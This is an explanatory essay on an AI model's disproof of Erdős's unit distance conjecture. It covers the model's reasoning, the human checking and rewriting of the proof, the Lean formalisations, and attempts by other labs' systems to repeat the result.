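On page 39 the model finds the mistake in its earlier objection. In a CM field, α/ᾱ has absolute value 1 in every embedding, however large α is, so the set of points doesn't have to accommodate the size of α, only the denominator of α/ᾱ.

Shankar identifies the paragraph beginning "Suppose optimistically that" as the crucial one. In it the model supposes that there are CM fields of growing degree in which a fixed prime p splits completely into principal ideals, meaning ideals formed by the multiples of a single number. It estimates that each of n points would then have about n^g neighbours, where g = log 2/log p. For p = 5, g is 0.43, which is impossible because the 1984 bound limits g to 1/3. For p = 11, g is 0.29, which is allowed and would still refute the conjecture. This time the model continues despite the impossible cases. It looks for the offsetting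 loss that must rule them out, and considers whether a smaller gain could remain.

Shankar writes that the model went through ideas quickly before this point and then worked towards the proof quite methodically. That is broadly right, but the next twenty pages are untidy. The model keeps worrying that the class group will cancel the whole gain, and on page 59 it goes back to constructions over finite fields that it had already rejected. Later on that page it assembles the argument and begins testing it for a fatal flaw. These are some of the difficulties it deals with after page 39:

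| Difficulty | Pages | How the model resolves it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ideals may not be principal | 39–50 | Compares ideals that belong to the same class |
| The lattice may be badly skewed | 41 | Averages over all shifts of the window |
| Fields in the tower may not be CM fields | 46 | Builds a tower of totally real fields, then adds i |
| Making chosen primes split may increase the discriminant too much | 50–57 | Chooses the base field first and the primes afterwards |
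| The class number may grow too fast | 43–76 | Counts ideals directly, using Minkowski's theorem |

The last of these nearly left a gap in the proof, which the model caught before anyone else read it. On page 59 the model uses an inequality that would bound the class number, with a note that it needs care. Ten pages later it writes that the inequality doesn't follow from the argument it had in mind, and describes the kind of series for which that argument would fail. It first substitutes a published bound that it attributes to Louboutin, and then, on page 75, gives a more elementary argument that needs neither the inequality nor the published bound. The model's final answer also relies on Minkowski's theorem.

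By page 78 the model has a complete argument using 2-towers, and it doesn't switch to 3-towers until page 119. Alon and colleagues call the reason for the switch unclear and mention only a line about "nuisances", but the surrounding pages show that the model switched so that its fields would stay totally real without extra conditions. Victor Wang later suggested using 2-towers, the kind the model had used first, for the companion paper.

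The model also came close to another of the mathematicians' simplifications. On page 58 it considers using each prime ideal many times, which is how Sawin later reduced the number of ordinary primes needed to one. It weighs the gain against the larger denominator, raises the possible problem with the class group again and moves on. But it had already noted that the size of the denominator didn't matter as long as it stayed fixed. Applying that here might have led to the simpler proof.

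### Why people missed it

Bloom argues that a mathematician would have had to meet four conditions to find this proof:

1. They spend significant time on the unit distance conjecture.
2. They seriously try to disprove it.
3. They think other number fields are promising enough to explore at length.
4. They know enough class field theory to recognise that existing results can supply the infinite towers.

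If one mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in ten thousand would meet all four. The real fraction may have been smaller, because few people were likely to meet both the first and last conditions. Those who worked on the problem were mostly combinatorialists, while those who knew about class field towers were mostly number theorists. The companion paper by Alon and colleagues illustrates this divide. Shankar and Wood, both number theorists, had never heard of the problem before learning of OpenAI's solution, and Litt knew little beyond its statement. Gowers, who works in combinatorics, says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail.

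The model did not face this divide. On page 47 it mentions theorems by Hajir, Maire and others about making chosen primes split, and on page 49 it assumes that a theorem of the kind it needs exists and continues. This matches Bloom's fourth condition almost exactly. It also means that the model didn't invent this part of the argument independently.

According to Litt, specialists may miss a short solution to a famous problem because they have settled on a wrong belief or a poor approach, or because the solution needs ideas from a field they don't know. He compares the disproof with two earlier surprises, both short, clever proofs of well-known conjectures: Dvir's of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Huang's of the sensitivity conjecture. Litt thinks such cases have been rare but suspects that mathematicians are about to discover quite a few more. If specialisation is the cause, he adds,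 it has kept mathematicians from doing some good work.

Neither explanation fully accounts for Tsimerman, who had the necessary number theory and was looking for a counterexample. At Boris Alexeev's suggestion, he tried fields of bounded degree, but he held back from letting the degree grow because such attempts often fail and take a lot of time that a mathematician could spend on something else. The model faced the same confusing choices about primes, windows and splitting, and in the rewritten text it gets several wrong before getting them right.

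Sawin's calculation for a fixed field shows why Tsimerman would have found no encouragement. It only gives Erdős's bound again. Suppose the construction uses every suitable prime ideal whose norm, a measure of size, is less than X. About half of all prime ideals split in the way the construction needs, so roughly X/(2 log X) are suitable, and each doubles the number of directions. The logarithm of the number of points grows in proportion to X. To a first approximation, neither quantity depends on the field.

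The choice of field affects only smaller terms. The largest of these are of order √X and come from the zeros of the field's zeta function, an analogue of the Riemann zeta function that encodes the field's prime ideals. These terms oscillate, so one field does slightly better than another for some values of X and slightly worse for others.

The model ran into the same obstacle. On page 28 it worked out the number of directions and the loss from the denominator for a general field, and wrote, "The degree cancels from the main ratio." It got further by considering, in the next paragraph, what would happen if the prime stayed fixed while the degree grew, but it took eleven more pages to work out why its objection to this was mistaken.

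### Measuring the proof in hints

Gowers's measure of difficulty, which came out of discussions with Jacob Loader, Marco dos Santos and Anand Tadipatri, is informally called "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Gowers replaces the computer with an expert and the program with a series of hints.

An expert could do without a k-bit hint by trying all 2^k possibilities, so instead of hint length alone, Gowers suggests a measure something like 2^k + t, where t is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof with the hint. Ten bits of hints would mean trying 1,024 possibilities, which might be feasible, but forty bits would mean about a trillion. He acknowledges that the measure needs further adjustment for the time spent exploring possible series of hints, and for hints that are short but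 very surprising.

To estimate the length, he imagines a book of general-purpose hints in which the most useful ones have the shortest codes. For the unit distance problem he proposes three:

- The first is to look for a counterexample, which experts would have found surprising.
- The second is, roughly, to generalise the best known construction. Once an expert thinks of Erdős's grid as the Gaussian integers, Gowers expects them to try similar number systems without further help.
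- The third, which Sawin supplied, is to let the degree of the fields increase while using prime ideals of bounded norm. Gowers thinks that in context even this could be compressed into a fairly general instruction.

He concludes that the whole series is probably quite short, even allowing for surprise and for hints he may have missed. Many of the necessary ideas were already in the literature, so an expert would either know them or need only a hint to look them up.

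The model's reasoning suggests that the third hint isn't enough, as Sawin suspected. By page 9 the reasoning included something very close to that hint, but it still took about thirty pages to reach the conclusion that the size of α didn't matter. But an expert on CM fields might have seen this at once. The length of a series of hints depends heavily on which expert receives it, and Gowers admits that it also depends on how motivated that expert is.

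Hindsight is also a problem, because people choose the hints after reading the proof, when they already know which of many plausible directions worked. Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious.

Gowers uses the measure to explain his reaction to the news. When Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told him about the result, Gowers misunderstood and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians might soon no longer be needed. He was very relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. He suspects that Guth and Katz's proof about distinct distances would have required a considerably longer series of hints, since it contained several surprising ideas with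 no obvious connection to the problem.

He tentatively concludes from this that AI may not be about to overtake mathematicians in general, but may have a distinct advantage on certain kinds of problem. It can draw on an enormous amount of mathematics and spend time on unlikely statements, so it does well when the proof doesn't need too many hints.

Gowers describes his reasoning as wild speculation and doubts that the conclusion will hold for long. He thinks it will still be true in two years only if AI is, for some fundamental reason, much less efficient than people at exploring possible hints, and he sees no obvious sign of this in the model's chain of thought. He bets that AI will soon solve many problems that mathematicians will find hard to dismiss as easier than expected. He also points out that even if AI can't yet find proofs that need a long series of hints, people find those very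 difficult too.

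## How the proof was checked and rewritten

According to *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, the automatic grader approved the model's proof before any mathematician studied it carefully. On the OpenAI Podcast, the researchers said they first asked the model to check the proof, and it seemed plausible. They may have meant the grader or a separate check. Either way, the check did little to establish that the proof was correct, since models are sometimes unreliable, as one of the researchers said.

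### The first readers

The researchers then asked two mathematicians at the company, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, to check the proof. Both doubted at first that a solution to a major open problem could be right. Sawhney called it "definitely wrong", though one of the researchers suspected that he had looked at it for only five or ten minutes. After about a day, they hadn't found a mistake. Sawhney was now 50 per cent confident that the proof was right, and the researcher, extrapolating, expected him to reach 100 per cent by the next night.

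Fifty per cent was a sensible estimate at that stage. Wei said on the podcast that he came to hope this was the one time in a hundred when a result that looks too good to be true is true. Suppose that figure is right, and that one wrong proof in a hundred is subtle enough to pass a day's reading by two good mathematicians. Out of 10,000 such results, 100 would be correct, and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones would also pass. A proof that passed would therefore be about as likely to be wrong as right. To be more certain, OpenAI needed readers who were more likely to spot a mistake in this kind of number theory.

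Sellke and Sawhney turned to Daniel Litt, who knew some of the algebraic number theory, particularly Golod and Shafarevich's infinite towers. In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Litt writes that he soon convinced himself the solution was correct and spent much of the following weekend thinking about improvements and variants. OpenAI also contacted a wider group, apparently a little later. Gowers recalls that he and the other authors received an email about the result the morning after Bubeck told him about it.

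Nobody involved seems to have published the date of the run or of the first check. The earliest date in the documents is Saturday 9 May, when someone working on the companion paper consulted Bloom's page about the problem. If that was the weekend Litt mentions, OpenAI approached him in the first week of May, but this is a guess. The announcement came on 20 May, so at least some outside mathematicians had eleven days or more to look for mistakes. Sawin submitted his paper with the explicit exponent at 00:37 UTC that day.

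### What the outside check was worth

Eleven days is much less than a journal usually takes, but the proof was short. Victor Wang thinks the checking went fairly smoothly because a complete argument fits into a few pages, at least for readers with a semester or two of graduate algebraic number theory. He writes in the companion paper that people might have been less willing to spend time on the details if the argument had been a bit longer. Nobody needed to check the model's 125 pages of reasoning either, because the proof doesn't depend on how the model arrived at it.

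Besides reading the model's proof, the mathematicians wrote a complete proof of their own, using a different kind of tower and one split prime instead of many. A mistake in how the model counted its primes, for example, would have invalidated its proof but not theirs. The companion paper is therefore strong evidence for the theorem, but weaker evidence that the model's own argument was correct in every detail.

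OpenAI chose these readers, whereas a journal's editors would have chosen the referees. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote on his blog, Xena, that the announcement came with testimonies from mathematicians "many of whom I knew and a few of whom I trusted" (*Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, 2026). But the readers also put their names to a full proof, so they risked embarrassment if a number theorist found a mistake in it.

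OpenAI particularly needed outside support after October 2025, when its staff had to withdraw the claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Only someone who knew the literature could have recognised that the solutions were already published, so checking the proofs line by line would not have prevented the mistake.

OpenAI therefore needed people who knew the history of the unit distance problem as well as people who could follow the number theory, and mathematicians of both kinds wrote the companion paper. Alon had co-written a recent paper on unit distances under other ways of measuring length. Bloom had publicly corrected the 2025 claim, so he had no obvious reason to be generous to the company. A published disproof of such a famous conjecture would also have been harder for everyone to overlook than a published solution to an obscure problem in Bloom's database.

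### Whether anyone debugged it

Some second-hand accounts say that OpenAI staff "debugged" the model's output. The word may come from another of Wei's remarks on the OpenAI Podcast. He said researchers learn to suspect a bug behind any result that looks too good, so when Chen and Wu told him about the proof, he decided to wait for them "to find the bug". He expected a mistake, but nobody found one. None of the three researchers described anyone correcting the mathematics.

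"Debugging" can mean looking for errors or repairing them, and OpenAI's staff did look for errors. People also edited the text and simplified the mathematics, which could be mistaken for repairing the proof. In his comments for the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Bloom writes that the AI's original proof was "completely valid", and that people at OpenAI and his co-authors then improved it significantly. The paper's footnote on the one-shot answer is consistent with this, describing the later work with Codex as refining the exposition.

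OpenAI says its staff did some "AI-assisted verification and rewriting" before sending a draft to outside mathematicians. This weakens the testimony, because people who saw only the draft wouldn't have known if someone had quietly fixed an error at that stage. But OpenAI later published the model's answer in the same file as the edited proof, so anyone can compare the two.

### What the editing changed

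Both versions use the same construction. The model builds its number fields first and then gets the points from them, while the edited version presents the geometry first and the fields second. These are some of the other differences, where d is the number of generators, ℓ the number of auxiliary primes, f the degree of the real field, R the radius of the window and Q the product of the split primes:

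| | Model's answer | Edited version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the proof | About 3 pages | About 9 pages, plus an appendix |
| References | None | About 30 |
| Number of split primes | d²/100, rounded down | (ℓ − 1)²/100, rounded down |
| Shift of the lattice | Some shift has enough unit pairs | Some shift that leaves points in the window has enough |
| Golod–Shafarevich inequality | For all finite groups of the relevant kind | The same, except the group with one element |
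| Upper bound on the number of points | (CRQ²)^(2f), with C unspecified | (4RQ²)^(2f) |

The proof works with either number of split primes, so the change is a matter of convenience. Since d is at least ℓ − 1, the edited version never uses more primes than the model did. It also states the number in terms of ℓ, which makes the number easier to compare with the bound on the class number.

The changes to the lattice shift and the inequality are closer to repairs. The model averages over all shifts of the lattice and concludes that some shift gives at least a certain number of unit pairs per point. Read literally, this allows a shift that leaves the window empty, since zero points require zero pairs. The edited version adds that the window must contain points and explains why such a shift exists. Empty windows add nothing to the average number of points or pairs, so if every nonempty window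 had too few pairs for its points, the average number of pairs would also be too low for the average number of points.

The model also writes that a finite group of the relevant kind with d generators always has more than d²/4 relations. The group with one element is an exception, because it has no generators and no relations, and 0 is not greater than 0. The edited version excludes this group. The exception doesn't affect the model's proof, because the model applies the inequality only when d is large.

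A careful referee might have noted both points, but a number theorist would fill in the missing words while reading, so the printed answer needed no substantial mathematical corrections.

That conclusion still depends on OpenAI's word that the answer is verbatim. The answer's formatting errors are some evidence that it is. One formula has "2, rd(F)" where the model must have meant 2 times rd(F), the root discriminant of the field F, and some sets are missing their curly brackets. These errors look like typesetting commands that lost a character or two in copying, and anyone polishing the answer for publication would probably have fixed them.

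Most of the editing added explanation. The edited version defines its terms, splits the argument into separate lemmas and surveys earlier work on the problem. It also shows that the new theorem refutes a 1997 conjecture by Erdős and Peter Fishburn, a consequence that isn't in the model's answer. They proposed that if each point in a set of n points has at least k others at the same distance from it, where that distance may vary from point to point, then k is at most n^(o(1)).

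To see why, take a set of n points with at least kn unit pairs and keep deleting any point that has fewer than k neighbours at distance 1. Each deletion removes fewer than k pairs, so deleting all n points would remove fewer than kn pairs, but the set has at least kn. The process must therefore stop with some points left, each of which has at least k such neighbours. The new sets have at least n^(1+δ) unit pairs, so k can be about n^δ.

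Wood complains in the companion paper that OpenAI's paper, even with the editors' references, fails to credit some closely related ideas properly. The published file cites Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna but not Ellenberg and Venkatesh, even though the companion paper's abstract lists their pigeonhole argument among the crucial ideas. Mathematicians usually assume that someone who omits a reference didn't know the work. Wood points out that this assumption makes little sense for a model that is in some sense familiar with all of the literature.

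OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the exchanges with Codex or the intermediate drafts, so outsiders can't tell which of these additions came from people and which from the software.

### Checking the proof in Lean

Expert readers do miss mistakes. Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (*Beyond the Library*, 2026) found one with Theo, their system for translating research papers into Lean. The mistake was in a paper that had passed review at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. One of its lemmas was false as stated, and Theo produced a counterexample that a computer verified. The paper's theorem may still be true, but its published proof doesn't work as written.

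Lean catches such mistakes with a small checking program called the kernel. Nobody had formalised the unit distance proof when OpenAI announced it. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a thread on the forum Tildes, skybrian quotes much of Buzzard's account of what happened next. On 26 May Buzzard received an email from Michael Freedman, a Fields medallist and the chief science officer of the company Logical Intelligence. Freedman said the company's system had translated the entire paper into Lean, and asked Buzzard to look at the translation.

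Aleph Prover formalized the proof in Lean. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) reports that the finished proof is 33,087 lines long. An earlier version of Aleph had failed at the task. The new one began by assuming about 30 results that Lean's main library, Mathlib, didn't yet contain, and eventually reduced these assumptions to two theorems from the 1960s.

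The two are the Golod–Shafarevich inequality and Shafarevich's bound on the number of relations in the symmetry group of an unramified tower. For the model's cubic field, the bound is d + 2, where d is again the number of generators. With ten generators, for example, the group has at most 12 relations, but a finite group would need more than 25, so the tower is infinite.

Theo's version is less than half as long, at 14,831 lines, and assumes the same two theorems. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues designed Theo to prove what a paper proves and assume what the paper only cites, much as a referee would. If Theo can't prove one of the paper's own steps, it leaves that step as an extra assumption. It left no such assumptions for OpenAI's paper, so it evidently could fill any gaps it found in the edited argument. The run's tokens would have cost about $2,500 at the model's list prices, but the researchers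 paid for a flat-rate subscription.

### What people still had to check

People still have to check that the formal statements mean what they should. Buzzard found errors in how Aleph's first attempt had stated the assumed theorems, and Aleph corrected them in a second round.

Logical Intelligence doesn't describe the errors, but even a very small one can make a formal proof worthless. For example, the model's prose stated the Golod–Shafarevich inequality without excluding the group with one element, which made no difference there. If someone stated the inequality that way in Lean, Lean could derive that 0 is less than 0, and from that contradiction it would accept a proof of anything.

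The theorem's formal statement needs the same care. Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, wrote one for lean-eval, a public collection of Lean challenges, and noted that it uses the ordinary distance in the plane. Lean's default distance for pairs of real numbers is the larger of the two coordinate differences. With that distance, if 500 points were on the left side of a unit square and 500 on the right, all 250,000 pairs across the square would be at distance 1. The number of unit pairs could then grow like n², so the theorem would be easy to prove, and Lean would accept a proof that didn't settle Erdős's problem.

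Outside mathematicians, including Buzzard, checked the statements in the Aleph proof, as did three mathematicians from Logical Intelligence. The company also ran Comparator, a tool that rechecks a proof with two separate kernels and looks for hidden assumptions.

### A formal proof with nothing assumed

Buzzard was impressed, but he saw an "elephant in the room" in the number theory that Aleph had assumed, which takes more than 100 pages to prove. That proof relies on global class field theory, which dates from the early twentieth century and still has no short proof. One of Buzzard's students had nearly finished formalising the easier, local part of class field theory. In 2025, formalising the global part had still seemed a fantasy to him.

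The assumption carried little risk in practice, because both theorems are in standard textbooks and number theorists have used them for decades. But it meant that the formal check covered OpenAI's argument and not every result the argument depends on.

On 26 June 2026 Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, announced a Lean proof of the counterexample that assumes only the axioms of mathematics. He had steered the company's new model, Sol, which wrote 1.2 million lines of code in three weeks, or about 57,000 a day. Mathlib's contributors wrote 2.3 million lines in nine years, or about 700 a day. Buzzard described some of Sol's code as horrible and some as decent. He ran it in a sandbox, because a malicious Lean file could damage his computer, and confirmed that it proved hard theorems about number fields.

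An OpenAI employee had thus used an OpenAI model to confirm an OpenAI result. That would be a serious conflict of interest for a human referee, but it matters much less for a Lean proof, because anyone can run the kernel on the code and read the statement at the end. plby's public GitHub repository, *Erdos90*, contains both the model's original proof and a version for lean-eval. The lean-eval version presumably proves the statement that Morrison had written, which would make an error in the wording less likely to go unnoticed.

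A weaker result also has a complete formal proof, by a different route. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* formalizes a one-page argument by L. Alpöge in Lean, assuming only Lean's standard axioms. It refutes only the sharp form of Erdős's conjecture, but OpenAI's prompt used that form, so Alpöge's argument independently confirms that the model answered the question correctly.

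## Attempts to repeat the result with other systems

Outsiders can't give the model the same prompt because OpenAI hasn't released it under any name they can identify. They can only test whether other AI systems can find the disproof. A success would make OpenAI's account more believable, but it couldn't confirm that the original run went as the company described. Anthropic staff reported a success in late May 2026, and Google researchers reported a partial one in September.

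### What a clean rerun needs

The proof has been on the web since 20 May 2026, so later models may have learned it in training, which researchers call contamination. A contaminated model could restate the proof from memory in new words, and a reader couldn't easily tell this from a discovery. A clean rerun therefore needs a model trained only on text from before that date. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the FrontierMath benchmarks, plans to apply the same rule to its collection of open Erdős problems. When comparing models, it can leave out any problem solved before a model's training ended. It adds that failures by later models should still be informative.

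The model must also be unable to find the proof online. But OpenAI's model had web access, so a rerun with no reading material would be harder than the original. One solution is the setup in *FrontierMath Erdős*, where models work offline with a copy of 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022. For the unit distance problem, a similar library ending in early May 2026 would come closest to the original conditions.

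The prompt used in a repeat attempt must not reveal the answer. Anyone writing a new prompt already knows that the conjecture is false, which Gowers considered a surprising and valuable hint. They could give that hint to the model just by asking for a better lower bound. Using OpenAI's published prompt unchanged would avoid this problem.

Finally, the researchers need to report every run and have someone check the proof. They know the problem has a short solution, so they have a reason to continue after twenty failures, when someone working on an open problem might give up. If the twenty-first run succeeds and they report only that one, the system looks much better than it is.

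Some work that resembles a rerun doesn't test whether a system can discover the proof. *Improving the lower bound for the unit distance problem* (nor, 21 May 2026) used GPT-5.5 Pro to improve the exponent, starting from the published proof. The Lean challenge that Morrison submitted includes an informal solution, so it tests whether a system can formalise a known argument.

### Anthropic's Mythos

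The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* quotes Sholto Douglas, an engineer at Anthropic, who wrote on X that the company's Mythos model could solve the problem with a "cute, simple proof". Staff used a system they had built after AI solved another Erdős problem, number 1196. The system gives the problem to several isolated copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running on Mythos, and each copy develops its own approach. One copy then summarises the findings and passes them to a new group of copies, which also work independently.

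This is a scaffold, and OpenAI says its model did not use one. Even a flawless rerun with the scaffold would not show whether Mythos could have found the disproof in a single run.

The nearest thing to a first-hand source is an unsigned 13-page proof, *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, which was on Anthropic's website by 26 May. The file doesn't mention Mythos, a prompt or a number of runs. The Decoder reports that Anthropic published a version of the proof prepared by another of its models, Opus 4.7, and this is probably that version. The only first-hand accounts of the run itself seem to be employees' posts.

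The 13-page proof refutes the sharp form of Erdős's conjecture but not the looser one. It gives sets of n points with at least

n^(1 + c · log log log n/log log n)

unit pairs, for some constant c > 0 and infinitely many n. The sharp form has a fixed C where this bound has c · log log log n, which grows without limit, so the sharp form is false. But the extra term in the exponent still shrinks to 0, as the looser form allows. The constant in the proof works out at 1/192, so even with C = 1 the new sets overtake Erdős's bound only when log log n is above 10^83.

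Daniel Litt called the Mythos result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's, which is fair as a comparison of theorems. But the Mythos result would have fully answered OpenAI's prompt, which asked only about the sharp form.

The proof also takes a different route, which OpenAI's model had considered and dropped. It gets its unit distances from units of number fields instead of from split primes. The fields come from an infinite tower and have both real and complex embeddings. OpenAI's model couldn't show that enough of these units were small, because they might be crowded in one direction and sparse in the others.

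A 1936 theorem by van der Corput removes this worry. It guarantees a minimum number of lattice points in any symmetric convex region based only on the region's volume, however skewed the lattice is. For example, if a lattice in the plane averages one point per unit of area, any square of area 80 centred on the origin contains at least 20 of its points.

The proof seems to stop just short of the full result. Let d be the degree of the field and M the size of the window from which the construction takes its points, and write T for log(M/4). The file's lemmas give at least

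½ e^(d(¼ log T − C′))

unit pairs per point, where C′ doesn't depend on d or M, and at most (2M + 1)^(2d) points. The file sets M equal to d². The logarithm of the number of points then grows like d log d, while the logarithm of the gain grows only like d log log d, so the exponent falls back towards 1. Suppose instead that M stays fixed, at a value large enough to make ¼ log T greater than C′. Both logarithms then grow in proportion to d, and the same lemmas give n^(1+δ) unit pairs for a fixed δ. Whoever or whatever wrote the file missed this, and the closing remarks ask only whether one might improve the bound by another iterated logarithm.

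Mythos apparently found other proofs too. Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* credits it with a construction that uses fields with many square roots and needs no infinite tower. This construction fits the description "cute, simple" better than the 13-page file does. Alpöge's one-page argument, which others formalised in *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, uses the same kind of fields. The Decoder reports that Mythos also found OpenAI's solution, but Anthropic does not appear to have published that version.

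Contamination through training is very unlikely, because six days is hardly enough time to train a large model on a new proof and then run it. The different routes are also some evidence against copying. The prompt is a bigger concern, because Anthropic's staff knew the answer when they ran the system and don't appear to have published what they told it. It is also unclear whether the "isolated" copies were cut off from the web or only from one another.

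### Google's Stellar Colosseum

*STELLAR COLOSSEUM* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold from Google Research that coordinates many copies of a model on long proofs. Some copies propose strategies, and others look for mistakes in them. Further copies each combine a few randomly chosen proposals and their criticisms into a better proposal, until a single strategy remains. The system then checks whether that strategy is definite enough to become a proof. If it is, the system divides the proof into sections, works on them separately and reviews the assembled result. It keeps a shared store of lemmas and failed approaches between rounds.

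After the disproof became public, the researchers ran this system on the unit distance problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro and no internet access. It produced a 22-page draft after 15 rounds of exploration. For open problems, some of the system's rounds start with slightly more than 100 proposals. If all 15 did so here, they started with over 1,500 proposals in total, counted before any were criticized or merged.

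Lin and colleagues write that the system independently arrived at the "central architecture" of OpenAI's solution. This is true of the fields, as both constructions use an infinite tower whose degree grows while the root discriminant stays bounded. But the draft also relies on "relative unit groups" and towers of mixed signature (fields with both real and complex embeddings). In those respects it looks more like the proof on Anthropic's website than OpenAI's proof, which combines split primes with a bound on the class number.

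The researchers describe the draft as "pursuing" a bound of n^(1+ε) with an explicit ε, but don't say that it proved one. They don't report that a mathematician checked the draft or that anyone translated it into Lean, and the system's own review is no substitute for those checks. On TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorems from theoretical computer science, an automatic grader accepted 54 per cent of the proofs that Colosseum produced with the same model, compared with 30 per cent for the model on its own. Nearly half of Colosseum's finished proofs therefore failed. The calculation with a fixed window suggests that the approach can work, but the draft may still contain a serious mistake.

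Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, so the model almost certainly hadn't seen the proof in training, but its prompt may have contained a hint. The draft's title includes the phrase "constructive lower bound for C₈₄". C₈₄ is apparently the unit distance exponent, since entry 84a in Tao's list of mathematical constants is *Erdős unit distance exponent*. A model without internet access probably didn't choose that label itself. If the prompt asked for a better lower bound on this constant, it directed the system toward disproving the conjecture.

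The scaffold would then have reinforced the hint. Its template for exploring strategies instructs each copy to keep trying to prove the target unless someone has already refuted it. This instruction would have helped if the target was a lower bound, but if it was Erdős's conjecture, the system would have been pushed to prove a false statement. Lin and colleagues published shortened templates but not the problem statement they inserted, and they don't say how many times they ran the system on this problem.

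### How clean the attempts were

In a third attempt, according to Brown, people later got GPT-5.5 to produce the disproof "with some steering". The model is old enough for a clean rerun, since GPT-5.5 Pro was already in use the day after the announcement, but a clean rerun also has to exclude steering.

| Condition | Mythos | Colosseum with Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 with steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
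| Trained before 20 May 2026 | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| No web access | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Neutral prompt | Not published | Not published, and doubtful | No |
| All runs reported | No | No | No |
| Outside check of the proof | Lean proof of a closely related argument | None reported | None reported |

None of the three meets every condition. Mythos provides the best evidence that another company's system could find a valid counterexample, although that company's staff knew that one existed. OpenAI's repeated runs are still the only ones with a measured success rate.

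No one seems to have published a rerun with any model released since May, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. A success by one of them would now be hard to interpret unless its developer disclosed the cutoff date of its training text. Models whose weights were available to download before 20 May would be better to test, because anyone can run them offline and as often as they can afford. They are probably weaker than OpenAI's model, so their failures would mean little, but a success from a neutral prompt would be strong evidence.

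### How companies documented later proofs

OpenAI disclosed more about the ten results it published in August, including which model it had used and roughly what the solutions cost. Lin and colleagues note that each result came with a Lean certificate. OpenAI also published walkthroughs of the reasoning, arranged by mathematical idea under headings such as "How a packing becomes a Fourier linear program", so they help more with understanding the proofs than with reconstructing the search.

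In October, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which refutes the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI released its own refutation on 26 October, so Claude couldn't have learned the answer from that publication. This makes the two results closer to independent discoveries than any of the unit distance reruns. Anthropic claims no human input only for the core algorithm, much as OpenAI's "one shot" described the mathematics in its May proof but not the edited text.

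*FrontierMath Erdős* has the fullest record of repeated attempts. After the main test, the researchers ran GPT-6 Astra again on many of the same problems, with varying budgets and settings. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271, and the six solutions seem to contain three different arguments. It disproved problem 1, perhaps the oldest of Erdős's open problems, in two of four attempts. The researchers left one of these disproofs out of the main score because they later discovered that it had cost $405, over the $300 limit. The model failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 other problems.

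## What "autonomously" meant

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that an AI system had "autonomously resolved" the problem, but didn't define "autonomously" there. The company was more specific in *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, which describes everything from the AI-written prompt to the AI grader's approval as completely automated.

People who disagree about the claim often use "autonomously" in different senses. In the narrow sense, an AI works autonomously if nobody helps it between the prompt and the proof. In the broad sense, it does so only if nobody helps at any stage, from choosing the problem to getting mathematicians to accept the result. Reading published work doesn't count as help in either sense, since every mathematician does that.

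Narrow autonomy is unremarkable in itself, since even a pocket calculator finds a square root without help once someone has pressed the keys. The claim about the disproof is interesting because the model did nearly all of the difficult mathematics after receiving the prompt.

### Who did each part of the work

| Stage | Who did it | Public evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building the model | OpenAI staff | Almost none about how they trained it |
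| Choosing the problem | Erdős posed it, and OpenAI put it in a test collection | Announcement and interview, but no list of the other problems |
| Writing the prompt | An AI | Full text, but not the instructions that AI received |
| Finding the idea | The model | A rewritten chain of thought |
| Carrying out the proof | The model | The answer, which OpenAI says is verbatim |
| Checking | An AI grader, then mathematicians inside and outside OpenAI | Signed comments, a second proof and Lean proofs |
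| Rewriting | OpenAI staff with Codex, then the nine outside mathematicians | The finished versions, but no drafts |
| Judging its importance | Mathematicians | Signed comments |

Outsiders know most about the later stages, because outside mathematicians took part in them and signed what they wrote. Outsiders depend on OpenAI's publications and interviews with its staff for everything up to the model's answer.

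Both definitions leave out how the model was built, which is fair only if OpenAI didn't prepare it for this problem. If staff had trained it on closely related constructions, they would have helped with the proof even if nobody interfered with the run. The case for autonomy therefore depends partly on OpenAI's denial that it targeted the problem, which outsiders can't check.

Erdős chose the problem in 1946, and generations of mathematicians agreed that it was worth solving. OpenAI, not the model, then included it in a collection, which took little effort. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician, told The Washington Post that scientists have to figure out which questions are fruitful. A geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, she said, but that probably isn't an interesting question.

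The model didn't discuss in its answer what the disproof means for geometry either, and the grader assessed only whether the solution was correct. Gowers judged the result's importance in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, writing that if a person had submitted the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation. Tsimerman said he would have accepted it for any journal.

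Some of the later human work went well beyond what was needed to accept the disproof. Sawin's paper, for example, improves on the model's theorem by giving an explicit exponent, but that theorem had already disproved the conjecture. According to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*, Sawin received OpenAI's email on a Friday night or Saturday morning, thought about it all weekend, and had decided by Monday to write the paper.

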